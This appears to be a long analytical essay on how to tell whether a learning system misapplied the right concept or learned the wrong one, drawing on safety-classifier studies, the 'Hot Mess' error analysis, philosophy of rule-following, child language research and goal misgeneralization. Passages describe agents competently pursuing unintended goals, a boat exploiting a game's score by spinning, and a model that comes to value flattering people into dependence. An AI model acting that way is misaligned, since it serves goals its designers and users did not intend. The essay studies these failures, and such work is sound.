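In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained small classifiers to label requests safe or unsafe, using one of three data sets for each classifier and testing it on all three. After training on one data set, the largest classifier scored 87.5 out of 100 on new requests from that data set, but 79.0 and 70.0 on the other two. New topics may explain part of this loss, but the data sets also differ in wording and in what their creators count as unsafe, so a classifier can lose points by correctly applying the standard of its training data.

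Islam and Surdeanu's discussion of individual words suggests a possible rival concept, that alarming words make a request unsafe. "Kill" appears mostly in unsafe requests, but someone may also ask how to kill a computer process. A classifier that had learned the rival concept would flag that question and miss harmful requests in mild language. As with the coat rule, researchers could write down these predictions before testing the classifier on a held-out topic.

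*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) provides more indirect evidence by comparing common and rare categories of harm. After standard training on pairs of better and worse answers, three models gave harmful responses to 29.7% of requests in categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data, compared with 16.5% in more common categories. A staged version of the training reduced these rates to 7.5% and 4.4%, but the rate for rare categories was still about 1.7 times as high.

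After standard training, the models gave harmful responses to 8.3% of requests involving physical harm and 32.6% of those involving economic harm. Physical harm made up 12.2% of the training data and economic harm 3.4%, but rarity may not fully explain the difference. Harm is also easier to see in a request about injuring someone than in one about a dubious investment. These categories were rare in training, but not unseen.

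*Poly-Guard* (2025) also reports large differences between categories. On Instagram's rules, safety classifiers had an average F1 score of 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity. An F1 score is high only if a classifier finds most violations and raises few false alarms. *Poly-Guard* suggests that the classifiers' developers gave some risks too little attention. But a platform can forbid false identities for reasons that have little to do with harm, so a classifier might miss these violations because it correctly applies a different concept.

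A model may also identify a request as harmful without identifying the kind of harm as new. *ProGuard* (2025) describes a test that removes half the categories from a list of harms and asks models whether unsafe content fits any that remain. General-purpose models such as GPT-4o-mini tended to force the content into one of these categories. This resembles the dog-and-cat network's forced choice, except that these models could have answered "none of these". But the test changes the list in the model's instructions, so it doesn't show how training on some harms affects judgments about others.

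*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) comes closer to a complete design. It tests separately whether a model detects that a request is harmful, explains why, and refuses it. It also uses examples of one category of harm to choose which weights to remove from a model, then tests the model on another category, after a manual check that the two don't overlap. The paper argues that different types of harm share a mechanism. If they do, training on one type could plausibly affect the model's behavior on others. But the model had already learned about many kinds of harm before the weights were removed, so the experiment can't show what it would have learned if some of those kinds had been missing from its training.

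The ferret test requires leaving a category out of the training for a label, then asking the model both to describe the new cases and to judge them. None of these studies did all of this.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so its answers can differ when a researcher asks the same question many times. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this variation to divide a model's errors into a part that repeats, which they call *bias* (in the statistical sense), and a part that varies, which they call *variance*.

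For a question with two answers, let $y$ be the correct answer, coded as 0 or 1, $f$ the answer in one sample, and $\bar f$ the average over many samples. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f-y)^2\big]}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(\bar f-y)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\bar f)^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

Suppose the correct answer to the ferret question, "cruel", counts as 1 and "acceptable" counts as 0. If the model answers "acceptable" in 27 of 30 samples, its average answer is 0.1 and its mean squared error is 0.9, of which 0.81 comes from bias and 0.09 from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share due to variance *error-incoherence*, which is 10% here.

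On a single question like this, the share adds nothing to the error rate. If the model is wrong a fraction $p$ of the time, the error is $p$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so error-incoherence is always $1-p$. It becomes informative over several questions:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Two models that give the same number of wrong answers can score differently. One that always fails on the same 30 of 100 questions and never on the others scores 0%, while one that fails 30% of the time on every question scores 70%.

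Hägele and colleagues mostly used a logarithmic version of this measure, and other versions gave similar results. They tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question or task. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions, even when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

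Variance made up a smaller share of larger Qwen3 models' errors on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, its share tended to rise with model size, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced systems are likely to fail inconsistently rather than by pursuing a stable wrong goal.

### Criticisms of this split

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that bias due to a lack of ability is different from bias due to a lack of propensity. A broken model that always gives the same answer makes perfectly repeatable errors, but it isn't pursuing a wrong goal. He also argued that in most of the experiments, larger models were as incoherent as smaller ones or less so.

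Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the original paper, replied that a lack of ability could itself cause a propensity, and wondered whether RobertM had meant "intention". He agreed that the broken model counts as coherent under their definition. He still thought the effect of task length was robust, and that greater intelligence didn't consistently make errors more coherent. Another reply on behalf of the researchers accepted that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

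Diagnosing failures on new subclasses requires RobertM's distinction. One model may falsely believe that ferrets enjoy cramped cages, while another knows the ferret is suffering but applies a standard that covers only dogs, cats and horses. Both may answer "acceptable" in all 30 samples, in which case both errors are entirely bias.

The result for reasoning length has other possible explanations. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that, for many questions, a long argument can plausibly support more of the possible answers than a short one can. Longer attempts would then vary more with any model, because of the questions. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the variance combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

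### What repeated sampling can show about a new subclass

If a model's errors vary widely, that counts against it confidently applying one wrong rule. A commenter on RobertM's post argued that a capable system with the wrong objective should fail consistently, citing the CoinRun agent. But a model's answers can also vary because a case is on the borderline of its rule, or because it has learned several standards and applies a different one each time. Another commenter noted that random choice is sometimes the best strategy in a game, so variation isn't always a sign of incompetence.

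The split also depends on how the researcher takes the samples. At a temperature close to zero, a model nearly always picks its most probable next word, so almost all its errors become repeatable even though it has learned nothing new. A model that gives the same answer 30 times to one wording may also answer differently when the wording changes. The researcher should therefore vary the wording, the owner and the size of the cage while keeping the ferret's suffering clear.

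It also matters at what level the answers are consistent. Jotautaitė and colleagues described their models as consistent, because the percentage of statements that a model called wrong varied by an average of only 0.9 points (one standard deviation) between runs. But suppose a model decided at random on every statement, with a 34% chance of answering "wrong". Over 1,003 statements, its percentage would vary by only about

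$$\sqrt{\frac{0.34 \times 0.66}{1003}} \approx 1.5\%$$

The percentage can therefore stay stable even when many individual answers change. But for six of the models it varied by about 0.2 points or less. Random answers would rarely produce so little variation, so these models probably repeated most of their verdicts. Confidence was also often very high where the researchers could measure it.

Finally, researchers have to specify the correct answer before they can measure bias. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear targets and distinguished two sources of bias. A model's average behavior can differ from what its training rewarded, or the training can reward something other than what the designers intended. If InstructGPT's raters preferred advice on stealing, its error comes from the second source. A researcher couldn't tell the two apart by taking more samples from the model and would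 have to examine the ratings.

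## Is there always a fact about which failure occurred?

There probably isn't always a fact about which failure occurred. There are facts about what a network represents and which features change its answer, but they don't always determine whether it misapplied the right concept or correctly applied the wrong one. To call the Dalmatian's label a slip, we have to know which label the network's own rule required. Philosophers were debating whether such facts exist long before modern image classifiers.

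### Plus and quus

The best-known argument comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke was presenting Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that he didn't endorse it himself.

Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then asks how she knows that she always meant *plus* by "+", and not *quus*. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, gives the definition:

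$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

All her past answers fit both functions. If she meant quus, the answer that agrees with her past use of "+" is 5.

So far this is the same problem as the yellow lines, where four rules fitted the same labels. Jackman, writing in the same collection, sets out Kripke's objection to the obvious reply, which is that she was disposed to answer 125 because she would have given that answer if anyone had asked. Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes. If she tends to forget to carry the one, she would answer 115. On the dispositional view, she would then mean some function for which 115 is correct, and she could never make a mistake. Her dispositions determine what she would answer, but not what she should answer given what she meant, which is what the sceptic asked.

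Kripke also objected that a person's dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to take in. This objection hardly applies to an image network. A network that takes color pictures of 224 by 224 pixels has an answer for each of the roughly $10^{362{,}500}$ possible inputs, and a researcher can find any of those answers by running it. But the objection about mistakes fully applies. If the network had learned the muzzle rule and spots distorted its measurement, its rule required "dog", whereas if it had learned the coat rule, its rule required "cat". Even a complete list of the answers the network would give would not show which answer its rule required.

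Kripke's "sceptical solution" gives up on finding a fact about what she meant. Other people may say that she means plus as long as her answers generally agree with theirs. *Solving Kripke/Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Paradox* resists this conclusion by treating the search for someone's rule as ordinary scientific hypothesizing, and the finitude problem as a form of the general doubt about induction. No finite set of observations proves a law of nature either, and few physicists conclude that there are no laws. This is a good reply to the finitude problem, but a hypothesis about someone's rule still has to specify which of her answers are mistakes.

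### Horses on dark nights

Jerry Fodor's proposal for identifying mistakes, in *Psychosemantics* (1987), starts from a crude theory that a mental symbol means whatever reliably causes it. Cows cause people to think "cow", but so do horses on dark nights. The theory therefore implies that the symbol means "cow or horse on a dark night", and that someone who takes a horse for a cow in the dark has made no error. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because the same reasoning can turn any error into the correct use of an either-or concept.

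Fodor's answer was *asymmetric dependence*. A horse in the dark triggers the thought "cow" only because it looks like a cow and cows trigger that thought. If cows stopped triggering it, horses would stop too, but cows would still trigger it if horses stopped, perhaps because of better lighting. The horse cases are therefore errors, because they depend on the cow cases and the cow cases don't depend on them.

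The idea seems to sort the two explanations of the Dalmatian correctly. If spots distort the measurement of the muzzle, repairing the measurement for spotted animals would stop Dalmatians from triggering "cat" without stopping cats. Cutting the link from cat-like muzzles to "cat" would stop both. The Dalmatian's link to "cat" therefore depends on the cats' link but not the reverse, so its label is an error by the network's own standard. Under the coat rule, cats and Dalmatians both trigger "cat" through their smooth coats, and cutting that link stops both at once. The network's "cat" would then mean something like "smooth-coated animal", which is true of a Dalmatian.

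The main objection is that the dependence may not actually hold. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that Fodor can't restrict himself to hypothetical cases that satisfy his conditions, and has to consider whether the actual laws governing a thinker's symbols depend on each other in this way. This is difficult to establish for a network because there are many ways to break the link between an input and a label. A researcher could add a spot detector to the coat-rule network that overrides the coat rule. Dalmatians would stop triggering "cat" while real cats still triggered it, so the original label would look like an error after all. To exclude this repair, she would have to say that it changes the network's concept, but the test was supposed to determine what that concept was.

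### The islanders and the aeroplane

Kripke's sceptic doubts that anything fixes the meaning of any word. Mark Wilson's *Predicate Meets Property* (1982) describes a more modest case, in which only one point of a word's meaning is unsettled.

Some islanders use the word "bird" but have never seen an aeroplane. If they first see one flying overhead, they call it a bird and go on counting aeroplanes as birds. If they first find one lying in the jungle, they take it for a kind of house and later deny that such things are birds. Either way, they believe they are using "bird" as they always have. Nothing in their earlier use favored either outcome, so it's hard to maintain that the word already covered aeroplanes, or that it already excluded them.

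By contrast, a trained network whose weights no longer change has a fixed answer to each photograph, regardless of the order of the photographs. Most of the maze agents trained with different random seeds also had a clear preference by the end of training.

A closer match would be a network that keeps training on its own labels. Suppose one copy is first shown Dalmatians in parks, where most of its training dogs were, and labels them "dog". Another copy is first shown them on sofas and labels them "cat". If each then trains on its own labels, the two copies could end up with stable, opposite labels for every Dalmatian. It would be odd to insist that one of them had departed from a concept they used to share.

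The designers can be in the islanders' position too. Designers who had never thought about dingoes might count them as dogs if they first met one begging at a campsite, and as wild animals if they first saw a pack hunting. In that case, the intended concept neither included nor excluded dingoes when the network gave its answer.

### Children who call a horse "doggie"

Psychologists have studied a similar question experimentally. Toddlers often apply a word too broadly, calling a horse "doggie" or a balloon "ball", typically between 12 and 30 months of age. This error is the opposite of the network's, since a horse isn't an unseen kind of dog. *A computational theory of child overextension* (Ferreira Pinto and Xu, 2020) lists three explanations from earlier research. The child's concept may be too broad to separate dogs from horses. She may see the difference but have no word for horses, so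 she uses the nearest one she has. Or she may know the word "horse" but fail to retrieve it in time.

All three produce the same spoken word, so researchers also test comprehension. They might show a child a dog and a horse and ask for the "doggie". A child who only lacks the word "horse" should choose the dog, while a child with a broad concept might choose either.

In *Who is 'Daddy' revisited*, Thomson and Chapman (1977) asked five children, aged from one year nine months to two years three months, to name pictures and point to them. They studied four over-extended uses in each child. They rejected the explanation that a word stood for a few fixed features, such as four legs and fur. If it did, those features should have accounted for most of the word's wrong uses, and the child should have made the same errors when pointing. They also rejected the idea that children deliberately use words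 they know to be wrong. They thought a better model would have to include unstable early concepts, retrieval errors and the history of each word, especially whether parents had accepted the child's use of it.

A pointing test can miss over-extension, because a child whose "doggie" covers horses may still choose the dog as the better example. Naigles and Gelman (1995), in *Overextensions in comprehension and production revisited*, therefore added trials where no puppet matched the word, and recorded where 99 children looked. When a match was present, the children preferred it. When there was none, they showed no preference if the word was "dog" or "cat", but they did if it was "cow". Whether a child had over-extended the words in speech made no difference to the results. Naigles and Gelman concluded that such errors in speech are "not diagnostic" of what a word means to the child.

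Later researchers have interpreted these results in different ways. Bergelson and Aslin (2017) cite them as evidence that errors in speech need not reflect a child's understanding, while Gershkoff-Stowe and colleagues cite them as evidence that children over-extend words in comprehension too. The exception for "cow" allows both interpretations. The lack of preference for "dog" is also ambiguous, because a child might look equally at two puppets if neither fits the word or if both fit it loosely.

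Ferreira Pinto and Xu showed that one store of concepts can produce errors in speech and correct answers in comprehension. In their model, the probability that a child uses word $w$ for thing $c$ depends on how similar $c$ is to what $w$ normally names, and on how often the child hears $w$:

$$p(w \mid c) = \frac{\text{sim}(c, c_w)\, p(w)}{\sum_{w'} \text{sim}(c, c_{w'})\, p(w')}$$

They describe a child in Leslie Rescorla's diary study who always picked out the strawberry when she heard "strawberry" but called strawberries "apple". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the child hears "apple" nine times as often as "strawberry", and that a strawberry has similarity 1 to the strawberry concept and 0.3 to the apple concept. She will call a strawberry "apple" with probability $0.27/(0.27 + 0.10) \approx 73\%$. In comprehension, the model gives the objects in front of her equal prior probability,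 so when she hears "strawberry" she will pick the strawberry over an apple with probability $1/1.3 \approx 77\%$.

An image network can take a version of the pointing test without retraining. A researcher shows it a Dalmatian and a cat and checks which gets the higher score for "dog" relative to "cat". If the network gives the Dalmatian a 40% probability of being a dog and gives most cats 5%, it labels them all "cat", but its scores still distinguish the Dalmatian from most cats, so it would pass the test. As with the children, a failure would be harder to interpret, because a network following a pure coat rule would also score a Dalmatian and a smooth-haired cat equally.

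### Patterns that are real but unwanted

In a typical adversarial example, someone changes the pixels of a dog photograph so slightly that people can't see the difference, and the network labels it "cat". Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the network may be responding correctly to a pattern that people can't see, even though the error looks like a simple malfunction.

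They define a feature as a function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With the label $y$ coded as 1 or −1, a feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label, and *robust* if it still does after the worst small change $\delta$ that an attacker can make:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

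Their claim was that ordinary photographs contain many features that are useful but not robust. They tested it as follows:

1. Take each training photograph, say of a dog, and choose a target class, say "cat".
2. Alter the pixels slightly until a standard network answers "cat".
3. Label the altered photograph "cat", though it still looks like a dog to people.
4. Train a new network on these photographs and labels, and test it on ordinary, correctly labeled ones.

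In one version the targets were random, so what people could see in a photograph gave almost no information about its label. In the other the targets followed a fixed scheme, so every dog was labeled "cat", for example. A network that learned the visible features under the fixed scheme would get ordinary photographs wrong.

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
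| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The new networks had learned patterns that also hold in ordinary photographs, even though their training images looked mislabeled to people. The original network's answer of "cat" was wrong by the designers' standard, but the feature it relied on did predict cats.

The replies narrowed this conclusion without overturning it. Gabriel Goh found that some information from robust features leaks into the random-target labels, but it accounts for only a small amount of accuracy. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify well. These seem to be bugs, and Ilyas and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples can have causes other than useful features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020)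 accepts that the features are useful, and suggests that people may miss them because they have weaker eyesight or cannot grasp patterns spread across a whole image.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, wrote that there is still no consensus on what causes adversarial examples. They favor *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. If an attacker raises each feature $i$ by $\delta_i$, and its overlap with the target feature is $\epsilon_i$, the target appears to rise by $\sum_i \delta_i \epsilon_i$. For example, raising 200 features by 0.1 each, with an overlap of 0.05, makes the target appear to rise by 1. In small artificial networks, they found that more superposition generally made attacks more effective, and that training against attacks reduced superposition. In a real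 image network, they could test only the effect of such training, using an indirect measure of superposition.

On this account, the error on the altered dog photograph is a measurement failure, because the network registers cat features that aren't there. But Gorton and Lewis also think the alterations carry combinations of useful features, which would explain why the new networks learned from them. The same error can then be both interference inside the network and a response to a real pattern.

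The relabelling experiment could be adapted to unseen subclasses. A researcher would collect dogs that the dog-and-cat network calls cats and cats that it calls dogs, train a fresh network on them with those wrong labels, and test it on ordinary poodles, terriers and smooth-haired cats. If the errors came from the coat rule, the fresh network would learn that rough coats mean "dog" and do well. If they came from spots that distorted the muzzle measurement, it would learn from dogs labeled "cat" and cats labeled "dog", and probably do badly. The researcher wouldn't have to guess the rival concept beforehand, but she would need both kinds of error, because a network trained only on dogs labeled "cat" would learn to answer "cat" every time.

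### A fact about the mechanism

Someone could argue that the network's internal mechanism always determines which failure occurred. The best evidence would then come from altering the numbers that represent the muzzle and watching the output, rather than from a probe. In many cases the result is clear. For example, if the output changes with the coat but not with the muzzle, the network classifies by coat.

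Other cases stay open even when the mechanism is completely known. Suppose a number inside the network rises when an animal has a dog's muzzle and falls when it has spots. It could be a muzzle detector that spots disturb, or an accurate detector of "dog's muzzle without spots". These describe the same function, so no experiment on the network can favor either. As with plus and quus, the training history doesn't help, because none of the training animals had spots and both descriptions fit everything that shaped the number.

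Someone who favors the description "muzzle detector" can reasonably reply that it is simpler, and that scientists prefer simpler hypotheses elsewhere. But simplicity is a property of descriptions, so the verdict about which failure occurred no longer depends on the mechanism alone.

### A more or less useful description

On another view, "wrong concept" and "failed measurement" are only descriptions, and the better one is whichever predicts more with less. Langosco and colleagues come close to this view. Their informal definition requires only that an agent "appears to optimize" a different reward, and they considered it enough for their purposes to show that a plausible rival goal exists. Their formal version gives a range of possible goals, each with a probability that depends on the behavior $\tau$:

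$$\eta_{\text{agt}}(R \mid \tau) \propto p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

A proposed concept should be judged by how well it predicts labels on new cases. "Rough coat means dog" is a good description if those four words correctly predict a thousand new labels. A list of exceptions predicts no new labels, so it doesn't count as a rival concept.

This view has trouble explaining why one repair works and another doesn't. Two descriptions may predict every label observed so far but imply different repairs, such as new weights in the last layer or better features in the earlier ones. If only one repair works, the network must already have differed from one that the other repair would have fixed. That difference is a fact about the network, regardless of which description people had found useful.

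### A matter of degree

Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the type of failure depends on whether a little tuning would correct the network's answers, not on what the network's own rule required. A researcher can test this, but "a little" has no sharp boundary. The relevant evidence is therefore a quantity, such as the number of labels needed or the share of lost accuracy that returns when a researcher refits the last layer.

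Mixed failures also seem common. Thomson and Chapman needed several causes to explain the errors of five children, the refits on BREEDS recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and Hilton suspected a mixture in the CoinRun agent.

Not every error can be divided into a share for each cause. The child in the strawberry example says "apple" 73% of the time. If she heard both words equally often, this would fall to 23%, a drop of 50 points. If strawberries didn't resemble apples at all, it would fall to zero, a drop of 73 points. The two drops add up to 123 points, more than the whole error, because 50 points of the error require both causes and are counted twice. Saying that her error is "60% conceptual" would therefore have no definite meaning.

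A network might fail to recognize a Dalmatian as a dog because of two flaws that combine. The spots make the muzzle harder for it to detect, and its weak preference for classifying by coat affects the answer only when the muzzle is unclear. Correcting either flaw might be enough to make the network answer "dog". A researcher could measure both effects exactly and still have no reason to call one of them the failure.

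## Which of these cases bear on how values generalize?

*Value generalization* is how a system's learned standards of good and bad extend to cases unlike those in its training. The yellow-line maze and the smiling faces bear on it most directly, although neither involves a moral question. The language-model studies involve moral questions, but people's answers to them may have been in the models' training data. The failures on held-out breeds and collapsed lungs are mostly evidence about what the systems can recognize.

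### Four conditions

A case bears on value generalization if it meets four conditions:

1. The system recognizes the new kind, including the facts that matter for judging it.
2. It treats the new kind systematically.
3. The training data left the intended treatment open.
4. More knowledge of the world would not by itself supply the answer.

None of these requires the system to be wrong. If a model learned about cruelty from dogs, cats and horses and then condemns the ferret's cramped cage, it has extended a standard to a new kind of animal, and that success is evidence about how values generalize, just as a failure would be.

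The first condition is needed because a model with a good standard can still give a bad verdict if it has a false belief, such as that the caged ferret is comfortable. The second excludes verdicts that change with the owner's name or the order of the sentences, since a model that gives them isn't applying any one standard that we could study.

The third condition excludes cases where the model simply learned what its trainers rewarded. If InstructGPT's raters preferred the advice on stealing, the model followed their preference and did not have to generalize. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a formal version of this condition for agents. It shows that if the training environment fits both the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that competently pursues the different goal in new situations, but not that it will.

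The fourth condition is the most contentious. A system that keeps learning about animals will find that Dalmatians can breed with poodles and get many of the same diseases, so grouping them together helps it predict things. Learning more therefore moves it toward the concept that the designers of a dog classifier want. If it learns more about ferrets, it will find out how much the caged one suffers, but not whether a ferret's suffering should count as cruelty.

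### Why values have no test against the world

Stuart Armstrong, one of the researchers behind ACE, made the main argument for the fourth condition in several forum posts in 2026. In *Value generalisation theory of change*, he pointed out that people state goals in terms of their own model of the world. "Prevent human suffering" refers to humans and suffering, not to atoms. If that model of the world changes enough, the goal may stop having a definite meaning. For example, it isn't obvious whether this goal covers an imperfect computer copy of someone's mind, or a mixture of a human and a language model.

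Factual concepts can break down in the same way, but people can test the replacements. In a companion post, *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) contrasted heat, a concept scientists refined, with vitalism, the idea that living things depend on a special force, which they dropped. A system whose goal is to prevent suffering can't drop the concept of suffering in the same way, even if it predicts the world equally well without it. It has to work out what suffering corresponds to in its new model. Armstrong thought that a system with unlimited observation and computation could settle the factual questions but would still face moral choices.

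He also gave the example of a game in which a boat earns the most points by spinning endlessly. A system can discover by exploring that spinning scores highest, but it can't learn from this that the designers wanted something else.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, written at the AI company Goodfire, describes a similar difference in how errors get corrected. Suppose a model has learned to expect the answers to logarithm problems to start with 2. When its simulation of a bridge goes wrong, it can trace the error to this habit and stop relying on it. Suppose instead that raters rewarded flattery along with niceness, and the model came to value making people dependent on it. No failed simulation will expose that value as a mistake, and if the model revises its values, it will do so according to the ones it already has. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it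 explains why the two kinds of error might respond differently as models become more capable.

One objection is that people's values are themselves facts about the world, so a system that knew enough about people could predict that they would call the ferret's cage cruel. One commenter on Armstrong's posts thought that language models already get their values from human writing, and that these values therefore extend about as far as people's own. The commenter expected the models to become uncertain where people would, unless later training spoiled this.

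Armstrong had already answered that an AI can know which course people would consider best without following it. This is a good answer for a system that acts, because a model deciding whether to help build the cage has to care how people would judge it, as well as predict their judgment. A model that only has to make the prediction faces a factual question. In the case of the computer copy of a mind, people may not yet have a settled judgment to predict.

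Armstrong went further and claimed that progress on factual generalization will probably not help with values, though progress on values will help with facts. The first claim seems too strong, because his own account of how a system would get from "smiling" to "happiness" requires it to learn a great deal about how smiles, hormones and reported feelings are related. Knowledge is necessary for extending a value, even if it isn't enough. Armstrong also has a stake in the question, since he proposed a research program or company to work on value generalization.

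*Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) argues the opposite, starting from the conjecture that a reward model, which only judges behavior, usually generalizes better than the system that has to produce the behavior. If so, a system might recognize good conduct in a new situation before it can carry it out. But the reward model also learns from examples, and if those examples fit two standards, being good at judging isn't enough to identify the one the designers meant.

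### The plucked chicken

In an old story, Plato defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken as a counterexample. Armstrong gave the language model Claude Fable 5 a disguised version of this story. In it, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. One listener, A, grabs B by the neck and says that B isn't a real human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener, C, says B fits the description and it would be wrong to exclude him. Armstrong asked the model who was right.

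Claude agreed with C. It noticed the similarity to the story and suggested that A should have looked for a plucked bird instead of grabbing his neighbor, but it did not consider that B might be the bird.

This looks like a failure of recognition. Claude was right that being small, pale or slow doesn't make anyone less human, but it was mistaken about what B was. Armstrong could have checked this by adding that B had a beak and asking again. He admitted that the prompt was misleading, because "fellow" often means a person, but he thought a good reasoner should have questioned the wording. Many people might not have either, and he reported no comparison with human readers.

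One commenter objected that people watching Diogenes would have had far more evidence than Claude did. The commenter estimated that a phrase of five tokens (words or parts of words) gives a language model only about 83 bits of information, while a glance at the chicken gives a person well over 17,000. Armstrong accepted that a component trained to describe scenes could solve this problem, but expected it to fail on other unfamiliar scenes. He added that people who expect steady improvement and people who expect endless new failures can both read the evidence as confirmation. The disagreement between Armstrong and the commenter was about recognition, so resolving it wouldn't settle how a model extends its values.

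Armstrong's other, better example is that someone can make slavery sound ideal, or a loving relationship sound like slavery, by leaving out the central facts and emphasizing secondary ones. Suppose a model receives the full record of a household, including the locked doors, the unpaid work and the master's kind words. The model has all the facts but still has to decide which matter most. If it approves of the arrangement because of the kind words, its standard is at fault.

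Another commenter thought that generalizing capabilities differs from generalizing values, even if the two are strongly correlated now. Armstrong agreed that generalizing capabilities doesn't automatically generalize values. Because of the current correlation, when a newer model gives better verdicts on unfamiliar cases, it is harder to tell whether it has better standards or just understands the cases better.

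### Better planning toward the wrong goal

Ngo and colleagues described a system in which the two would be separate. It plans with a learned transition model and a learned reward model. The transition model, $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The reward model, $p(r_t \mid s_t)$, predicts how much reward each state will bring. The system uses the transition model to predict the results of different plans and the reward model to choose among them.

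Improving the transition model would probably reduce capability misgeneralization, because the system would predict the effects of its actions more accurately. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the system would plan more competently toward the wrong outcome.

In one of Langosco and colleagues' games, for example, the agent earned rewards for opening boxes, and each box took one key. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so it was always worth collecting another key. When keys outnumbered boxes in testing, the agent kept collecting keys it no longer needed. If an agent with this habit planned its moves, a better transition model would help it find quicker routes to useless keys. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns more generally that more capable systems could pursue misaligned goals more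 effectively.

Better knowledge sometimes helps with both failures. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose a target and then estimate whether they can reach it. According to this work, better estimates reduce both kinds of misgeneralization because they make the agent less likely to choose problematic targets. This works when the wrong target is out of reach, but the useless keys are easy to reach, so the agent would have no reason to reject them.

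### Does the failure shrink as models improve?

Building on Ngo and colleagues' argument, researchers could diagnose a failure by training models of increasing ability on the same labels and testing them all on the same unseen subclass. If the models fail because they can't recognize the subclass, the failure should shrink as ability increases. If they have learned the wrong concept, the failure should persist, or become more consistent as the models get better at applying that concept.

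*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) provides some evidence for the first pattern. Language models of different sizes learned from the same examples of reasoning. The more capable models generalized better, while the less capable ones tended to imitate the surface form of the examples. But this result also shows a weakness in the test. The stronger models seem to have learned a different rule from the same data, so a wrong concept may also disappear as models improve.

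A failure can also persist for reasons unrelated to concepts. ConvNeXt did no better than ResNet-50 on the unseen subclasses in BREEDS, but both had trained from scratch on the same photographs, so the newer model had no extra information about animals. When a failure disappears, the newer model may have seen the subclass in training. Armstrong made this point about the classifier that confused wolves with snow. A well-trained image model could probably solve that problem with enough pictures of wolves and dogs, but then the test cases would no longer be new to it.

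With language models, researchers can improve the test by scoring descriptions and verdicts separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weaker model correctly describes the distress of 60 out of 100 caged ferrets. It calls 30 of those 60 cages cruel, and none of the others. A stronger model correctly describes 98 and calls 49 of those cages cruel. The number of wrong verdicts falls from 70 to 51, so the failure seems to be shrinking. Among the cases that each model described correctly, however, half the verdicts are still wrong. The improvement came entirely from recognition. (The 38 additional cases might be harder to judge, so the researchers should also compare the 60 that both models got right, if they are the same ones.)

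Even a clear trend might not continue. *Sharp left turn discourse* argues that observing today's language models can't settle whether an AI's motivations would survive repeated, drastic changes in its ideas and available options. The test can diagnose a failure in existing models, but it provides much weaker evidence about systems that think in very different terms.

### Applying the conditions

The table applies the four conditions to the main cases. "Yes" means that the case meets the condition.

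| Case | Recognizes the new kind | Treats it systematically | Treatment left open | Knowledge not enough | Bears on values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out breeds (BREEDS) | Partly | Unknown | Yes | No | Very little |
| Collapsed lungs without drains | Not small ones; larger ones unclear | Probably | No | No | No |
| Waterbirds without mismatches | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Somewhat |
| Yellow-line maze | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
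| Smiling faces (HappyFaces) | Yes, for programs that do well | Yes, for programs that do well | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| InstructGPT on stealing | Probably | Unknown | Doubtful | Yes | Not shown |
| Speciesist statements | Probably | Mostly | No | Yes | A little |
| Unfamiliar topics of harm | Not tested | Not tested | Unclear | Mostly | Not yet |

The refits suggest that the networks could recognize some of the held-out breeds, but nobody has shown that their errors follow a rule. The training data didn't determine how a network that started with no knowledge of animals should classify these breeds, while people could answer from what they already knew.

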